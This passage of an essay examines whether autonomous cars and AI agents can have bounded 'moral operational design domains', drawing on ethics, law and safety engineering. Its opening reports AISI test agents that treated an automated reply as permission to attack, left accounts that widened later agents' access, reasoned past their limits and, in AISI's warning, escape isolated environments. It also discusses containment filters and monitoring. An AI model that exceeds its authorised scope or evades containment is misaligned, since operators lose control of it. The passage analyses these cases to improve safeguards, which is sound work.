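Permission can be open to interpretation as well. In AISI's simulations, Astra often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Asking is an improvement, but the handover failed because, in Khlaaf's terms, the test had a place for a human in the loop but no human to fill it. An operator could reduce this risk by making the tool unavailable until a named person approves the specific action, so that a vague reply would not give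 the model access.

An agent, unlike a car, can also change the conditions that define its domain. It can create an account, obtain a password or install a program, and then do things that were impossible when its operator wrote the scope. In AISI's July runs, the accounts that one agent left behind changed what later agents could do. A monitor that checks permissions only at the start of a task would miss such changes, so it has to check them throughout the task and across all the agents that share an environment, much as Waymo would have had to watch its whole fleet during the power cut.

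### Narrow domains or trained judgement

These incidents seem to support Khlaaf's preference for narrow, specific domains. An agent that can only copy records between two databases needs far fewer tests than one that can use the whole internet, and its operator can enforce most of the limits with permissions. After its July incident, AISI decided that containment should not depend on a model complying with its boundaries. It is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test and finer controls on network access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

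Narrowing a domain adds work and delays, and people buy general-purpose agents largely to avoid specifying every step. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools they needed for the task. A list of approved websites might have preserved most of that benefit, but someone would have to write and update the list, and an agent that needed an unlisted site would have to wait.

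The aviation comparison also works better for products with a single use. A company that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model can assess that one use, just as an aircraft maker certifies a whole aircraft, including engines bought from another company. An agent that takes whatever task a user types has no single use to certify. Its domain is the authorised scope, which the user may write in one sentence, without the testing that goes into a car's ODD.

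Supporters of trained judgement point out that no list of rules is complete. Suppose the travel company's agent notices, halfway through copying the records, that anyone on the internet can read the new database. Copying the rest is within its scope and breaks no listed rule, but it would expose more customers' data. A well-trained agent would stop and tell someone. OpenAI calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer. Anthropic's constitution likewise relies mostly on explaining values and reasons, alongside a few absolute prohibitions.

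An agent's judgement is also the safeguard that remains when a technical barrier fails. In Anthropic's three incidents, the barrier was already gone, and the only agent that stopped did so on its own judgement. Barriers fail quite often. Even in AISI's December tests, a configuration error gave the models more access to the simulated network than the researchers intended.

As a hypothetical example of how the two kinds of protection combine, suppose an agent tries to leave its scope in 5% of difficult tasks and a network filter stops 99% of the attempts. An attempt then succeeds in 1 in 2,000 of these tasks, or 1 in 20 if somebody misconfigures the filter so that it stops nothing. Better training that cut the attempts to 1% of tasks would lower these rates to 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. A working filter prevents more escapes than the training does, but the training helps whether or not the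 filter works. AISI warns that models are getting better at escaping isolated environments, so the filter may also become less effective over time.

The evidence against relying on an agent's judgement alone is strong. When AISI did so in July by leaving out an explicit limit, Mythos 5 argued itself out of a correct conclusion. It therefore seems sensible to let an agent use its judgement to narrow its authorised scope, but not to widen it without approval. The travel company's agent should be free to stop copying when it sees the exposed database. It should not be free to log in as an administrator and change the security settings, however helpful that might be, until someone at the company agrees. Similarly, under German law a driverless shuttle can refuse a supervisor's dangerous instruction but can't cross a solid line on its own initiative. The rule will sometimes be too strict, for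 instance if nobody answers while strangers are downloading the customer records. To prepare for that case, an operator can authorise the agent in advance to take the new database offline, which is easy to reverse.

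## Can moral relevance be bounded like weather or road type?

An agent that finds customer records exposed to the whole internet should stop copying them, even if nobody wrote a rule about it. Someone writing the rules more carefully might have thought of that case but would have missed others. Philosophers disagree about whether such omissions come from too little effort or whether no list could capture what matters morally. But part of the difficulty comes from the form of an ODD, and engineers can fix that part.

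### Situations and actions

An ODD is a set of situations, but "ought" applies to the actions a system can take in them. After the San Francisco collision, the Cruise car could stay where it was or pull over, and the right choice depended on where the pedestrian was. The table compares this situation with a second one.

| Situation after a collision | Stay still | Pull over |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody may be under the car | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
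| Nobody is near the car, which is blocking an ambulance | Unacceptable | Acceptable |

A list of situations can only include or exclude a whole row. If designers include every situation that has at least one acceptable action, both rows are inside the domain and the list prevents nothing. If they include only situations in which every action is acceptable, both rows are outside it, but the car is already in one of these situations and must act. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to mark the four cells as acceptable or unacceptable, and a list of situations can express only 2² = 4 of them.

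In Shakeri's set notation, the remedy is to add the action as another attribute. If A is the set of possible actions, the moral domain becomes a subset of

D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ × A

ODDs already do this to a small extent, because they include the vehicle's own speed as an attribute. The care robot's rules and the catalogue entry for the cyclist also pair conditions with responses. When a system leaves this kind of domain, it usually needs to act differently rather than hand over control.

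Whether an action is acceptable can also depend on the alternatives. Driving onto an empty pavement is wrong if the car could brake instead, but may be right if it would otherwise hit a child. The software therefore has to identify its options before it can assess any of them. In a value conflict, there may be no fully acceptable option, so the domain has to rank the options as well as set a boundary.

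### Reasons that change with their surroundings

*Moral particularists* doubt that anyone can fill in the cells from general principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the philosopher Jonathan Dancy has done more than anyone to defend a radical version of this view. Its main argument is *holism about reasons*, the claim that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. In an example from the same encyclopedia's *Moral Particularism*, the fact that something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but can be a reason to do it as a protest against a law that interferes in private life.

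A passenger's wish to arrive quickly is normally a reason for a driverless car to keep going, but not if the passenger is following a former partner home. Particularists call a fact that cancels a reason in this way a *defeater*. An *enabler* is a condition that a reason needs in order to count, and an *intensifier* makes a reason stronger. If holism is true, the weighted sum in the cyclist example had the wrong form, because it gave punctuality a weight of 0.1 whatever the purpose of the trip.

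An ODD condition resembles what particularists call an *absolute* principle, which makes every action of a certain kind wrong, whatever else is true. A car whose ODD excludes rain above 2 millimetres per hour is outside its domain in heavier rain, however good the reasons for driving. Absolute principles leave no room for real conflict between moral reasons. If two of them exclude every option, one must be mistaken and has to be amended. *Contributory* principles can conflict, because each only counts for or against an action and doesn't determine whether it is right overall.

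Generalists, who defend moral principles, reply that reasons may vary in regular ways. If only a limited number of facts can defeat a passenger's wish to arrive, someone could list them. Kant's ethics arguably works like this, since a person's happiness counts in favour of an action only if pursuing it is consistent with the moral law. Dancy objects that, if holism is true, any such regularity would be a "cosmic accident". Generalists answer that this depends on what moral properties are, which holism doesn't settle. Holism therefore doesn't rule out a moral domain, but it does show that a list of reasons will go wrong if it omits their defeaters.

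Some reasons may not vary with the situation. Cullity (2002), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, describes a weaker particularism that allows for both reasons that vary and reasons that don't. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, suggests that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. A moral domain could include such fixed reasons, but they are contributory, meaning that other reasons can outweigh them. A vet's injection hurts a dog, for example, but the vet should often give it anyway. A fixed reason can therefore require the system to consider suffering in every situation without excluding any situation from the domain.

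Another reply is to treat principles as defaults. The philosopher Richard Holton suggests that "lying is wrong" contains a hidden clause: an action is wrong if it is a lie "and that's it", meaning no other principle overrides this one, given the facts. Mark Lance and Margaret Little say instead that lying is wrong under normal conditions, which exclude games where deception is part of the fun. The ordered exceptions in the care robot's SLEEC rules are a practical version of the same idea. Defaults work well in common cases, but something has to recognise when a default doesn't apply, and no sensor can do this.

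Engineers can instead use a restrictive definition, which treats anything unlisted as outside the domain. This helps if the car can detect that conditions are unusual. But the trip to the former partner's house has an ordinary passenger, road and destination, so a monitor for unfamiliar conditions wouldn't flag it. Excluding every trip whose purpose the car can't verify would rule out this one, but it would also rule out nearly all innocent trips.

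John McDowell argues that practical wisdom can't be fully reduced to principles. A person knows what to do, he writes, "not by applying universal principles, but by being a certain kind of person". Generalists point out that people can also see at a glance that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules. This comparison shows that moral perception is compatible with rules, but it doesn't give a designer rules to write down.

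A moral ODD can be useful without being a complete theory of right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *standards*, which explain why actions are right, from *guides*, which help people choose. "Buy low and sell high" explains success in the stock market, but "have a diversified portfolio" is better advice. A moral ODD only has to be a guide, so it can be wrong in some cases and still be worth having if the system behaves better with it than without it. David McNaughton, another particularist, calls moral principles "at best useless and at worst a hindrance". That may be true for a perceptive person, but a car that can't recognise what matters has no better judgement that a rule could hinder. His objection is harder to answer for an AI agent that sometimes notices more than its instructions mention.

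### Where general words stop being clear

People who agree on a principle may still not know whether it applies. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the *open texture* of language in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a car, but whether it covers a child's electric toy car is unclear. Hart thought this happens because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee.

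A moral ODD might exclude "school areas", a term that is clear enough at 8:30 on a school day but less so in August or during an evening class for adults. The designer can remove the doubt by replacing the words with figures a car can check exactly, such as within 200 metres of a school gate from 7 a.m. to 5 p.m. on school days. But precision can't make the rule fit its purpose. The car would still drive through on a Saturday when hundreds of children are arriving for a sports competition.

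Lawyers and doctors deal with this by codifying only part of what they do. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes how English negligence law requires manufacturers to take reasonable care without defining it in figures. Meeting official minimum standards is generally evidence that a manufacturer was careful, but a regulator's approval does not rule out liability. Written standards cover routine cases, and a court can still consider what was reasonable in an unusual one.

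One medical example is AI Clinician, software that advises on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. Its domain includes only patients who meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, which are narrower than earlier definitions that could have covered almost everyone in hospital. The software uses 48 variables to assign a patient to one of 750 states. It then recommends one of five dose levels for fluids and one of five for drugs that raise blood pressure, and the doctor makes the final decision. Because the software works only from the electronic record, it could recommend more fluid for a patient who a doctor can see already has too much.

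Partial codification therefore works if somebody with judgement can deal in time with the cases the code doesn't settle. A court can take months and a doctor perhaps minutes, but a car at 50 km/h has seconds. If nobody can step in, the car has to follow the code or use its fallback, even if both fit the case poorly.

### No neutral ground on an ordinary street

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues define the moral ODD as a domain of "morally loaded situations", which suggests that other situations have no moral load. *Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) gives reasons to doubt this. Much of the debate about driverless cars is about *trolley cases*, in which a collision is unavoidable and the car has to choose a victim. Himmelreich suspects that such cases rarely arise in practice, because a car with enough control to choose could often avoid the collision. He is more interested in everyday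 situations, such as how a car should approach a pedestrian crossing with limited visibility.

A human driver slows down at a crossing by feel, but a manufacturer has to specify how much a car should slow, and every car with the same software then follows that rule at every crossing. Slowing down more makes pedestrians safer but delays traffic, and harder braking and acceleration also affect emissions. In an invented example, a fleet approaches a million crossings a day, and driving more cautiously adds two seconds to each approach and prevents one collision per 100 million approaches. Over a year, this would prevent three or four collisions and add more than 200,000 hours to passengers' journeys. Nobody making a single trip would notice the difference, but the manufacturer has to decide whether preventing those collisions justifies the delay.

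Copying human drivers doesn't avoid the choice. Himmelreich cites studies in which drivers' willingness to give way varied with pedestrians' age, race and income. Software trained on such driving could learn the same habits. Liability law can create another bias. Because damages in the United States depend partly on the victim's lost income, a manufacturer could save money by making its cars drive more carefully in rich areas than in poor ones.

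Himmelreich does not discuss ODDs, but his argument implies that a car is never in a morally neutral situation. Outside its domain, the car still delays some people and endangers others, and the Cruise case showed that the fallback is itself a moral act. A moral ODD therefore can't simply separate the situations where ethics matters from those where it doesn't.

The boundary could instead separate the choices that people have settled from those they haven't. Choices about ordinary situations are easier to settle because the situations recur so often. A city could try one approach speed at its crossings for three months, count the near misses and delays, and then change it. Nobody can run such a trial for an event that happens once in ten years. This approach keeps the idea of a boundary, but it gives designers much more work because they have to justify how the car drives everywhere.

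### Who may draw the line

A weather limit, such as 2 millimetres of rain per hour, also contains a value judgement about acceptable risk. But engineers who disagree about the limit can still agree on how hard it is raining, while people who disagree about whether a car treated a cyclist with respect may have no shared measurement to refer to.

Waiting for moral agreement won't produce a boundary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* notes that philosophers have searched for true moral principles throughout history, and none has won wide agreement. Himmelreich concludes that autonomous vehicles pose mainly the political problem of how people with different values can live under common arrangements. In a magazine article from the same year, Himmelreich adds that a city or society has to agree on the answers because the questions concern everyone in it.

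An authority can decide what cars may do without deciding who is morally right. Speed limits work this way, and people who think a limit is too high can obey it while campaigning to lower it. But any such limit may be mistaken, so the people it affects need a way to have it changed.

The alternative is to let passengers choose. Himmelreich mentions personal settings that would let a passenger who is running late pay for a faster trip. This respects the passenger's values, but the pedestrians at the crossing have no say in the setting.

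Burton and colleagues propose that design teams use *reflective equilibrium*, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Engineers, lawyers and people with experience of the setting would work through it as follows:

1. They use simulation to find boundary cases, such as a car that could avoid an obstacle only by exceeding the speed limit.
2. They judge what the car should do in each case.
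3. They compare these judgements with their moral principles and with what is technically possible.
4. They revise the judgements or the principles until the two fit together. If no acceptable behaviour emerges, they restrict the ODD or redesign the system.

This gives each limit a reason that others can examine. But two teams could each reach a consistent position and still disagree about whether to tolerate speeding. Burton and colleagues want the judges to be people who would not gain personally from the result, ideally with a regulator overseeing them. They also warn that the process needs firm management to keep up with the technology.

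Deliberation can also begin when a system reaches a boundary, as with the bank's 80% limit on pass rates. Such a limit only has to identify cases that deserve a closer look, so the Delft group's concession that moral boundaries stay blurred is easier to accept here. But someone has to be available to review those cases, and the system has to be able to wait.

### Does a moral domain close the gaps or move them?

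Burton and colleagues identify three gaps that arise when people hand decisions to a machine. All three result from complex surroundings, a complex system, and the transfer of the decision itself.

The *semantic gap* is the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification requires. Machine learning lets software learn behaviour that nobody can write down, but this only moves the problem, because engineers then have to show that the learned behaviour matches the intention. They can't assume that it does. The software may rate an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame, then as 26% likely to be a person and 67% likely to be a road sign in the next, almost identical frame.

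A moral ODD would probably move the gap between what people intend and what engineers specify again. A narrower domain leaves out situations that are hard to specify, though Burton and colleagues note that such restrictions reduce what the system can do. Adding values also gives engineers more intentions to specify. If "independence for older people" becomes "at least one pick-up per hour at each care home", the car company can check the condition, but this creates a new gap because hourly pick-ups don't guarantee independence.

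The *responsibility gap* arises when people contribute to harm but don't deserve blame for it, because they lacked control or relevant knowledge. A written domain helps with knowledge, for the same reason it helps with tracing, but it helps less with control. An engineer may know that the car should not frighten cyclists but be unable to build one that detects fear. Reflective equilibrium is also limited, since Burton and colleagues offer it only for the part of the gap that arises during design.

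The *liability gap* concerns compensation. Burton and colleagues discuss it under English law as it stood in 2019. If a courier carelessly injures a pedestrian, the pedestrian can usually claim from the courier's employer, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A delivery robot isn't a legal person, so it can't commit a civil wrong for which the company using it would be liable. The pedestrian would have to prove that the company itself was at fault, or claim from the manufacturer, which may have a defence if the defect arose after the sale. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 made insurers liable for automated cars but left the gap open for other machines.

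A moral ODD could help the pedestrian if the robot was outside its domain, because the company's decision to use it there would be evidence of fault. If the robot was inside its domain, the ODD could make a claim harder, because a company that had observed every written limit would have good evidence that it took reasonable care. The pedestrian might then receive nothing. Burton and colleagues avoid this problem by proposing a law that makes whoever uses an autonomous system liable for it as if it were an employee, so the pedestrian would not have to prove that the company was at fault.

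In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) still describe gaps in the safety case for AI-based autonomous systems. They say only that their combined extensions to existing methods may partly reduce these gaps.

### Blaming whoever leaves the domain

A written domain also gives developers a way to shift blame. Suppose a carmaker's domain requires the driver to watch the road at all times. If the driver looks away for four seconds and the car hits somebody, the car was outside its domain, and the company can blame the driver. If 7 of 10 crashes happen this way, the company can report that only 3 happened inside the domain. It could improve its figures further by adding conditions that drivers often fail to meet.

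Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn against making people scapegoats for such exits. They argue that responsibility should not exceed authority, nor authority exceed ability. By this test, if most drivers can't stay attentive for an hour with nothing to do, the company shouldn't make their attention a condition of safe use and then leave them to manage it alone.

AI Clinician raises the same problem. Doctors who form their own opinion about every patient gain less from the software, while those who accept its recommendations without question no longer treat them as advice. A developer could require doctors to check every recommendation but should expect busy ones to skip the check. Burton and colleagues suggest considering such foreseeable misuse during design. They also want the safety case, the evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe, to show how responsibility is divided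 between manufacturer, operator and user.

The main argument for writing the limit down is that other people can then challenge it. Without a written domain, a company can decide after an accident which uses it had intended. If the domain is written down, a regulator or an injured person's lawyer can ask whether the advertising matched it, whether the driver could tell that the car was leaving it, and why the car kept going. For example, the car in the Delft paper's driving scenario needs an alert driver but doesn't check for one. If the written domain required constant attention, that mismatch would be hard to defend, since the company could have installed a camera to watch the driver's eyes and made the car slow down when the driver looked away from the road.

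This works only if outsiders can see both the domain and how often vehicles leave it, and if somebody has the power to demand changes. German authorities can require a manufacturer to hand over its software, whereas seven American companies refused to tell a senator how often their remote staff intervene. If records showed that drivers looked away for more than four seconds on a third of all trips, the company could hardly treat each case as one driver's mistake, and a regulator would have good grounds to require a change to the car.
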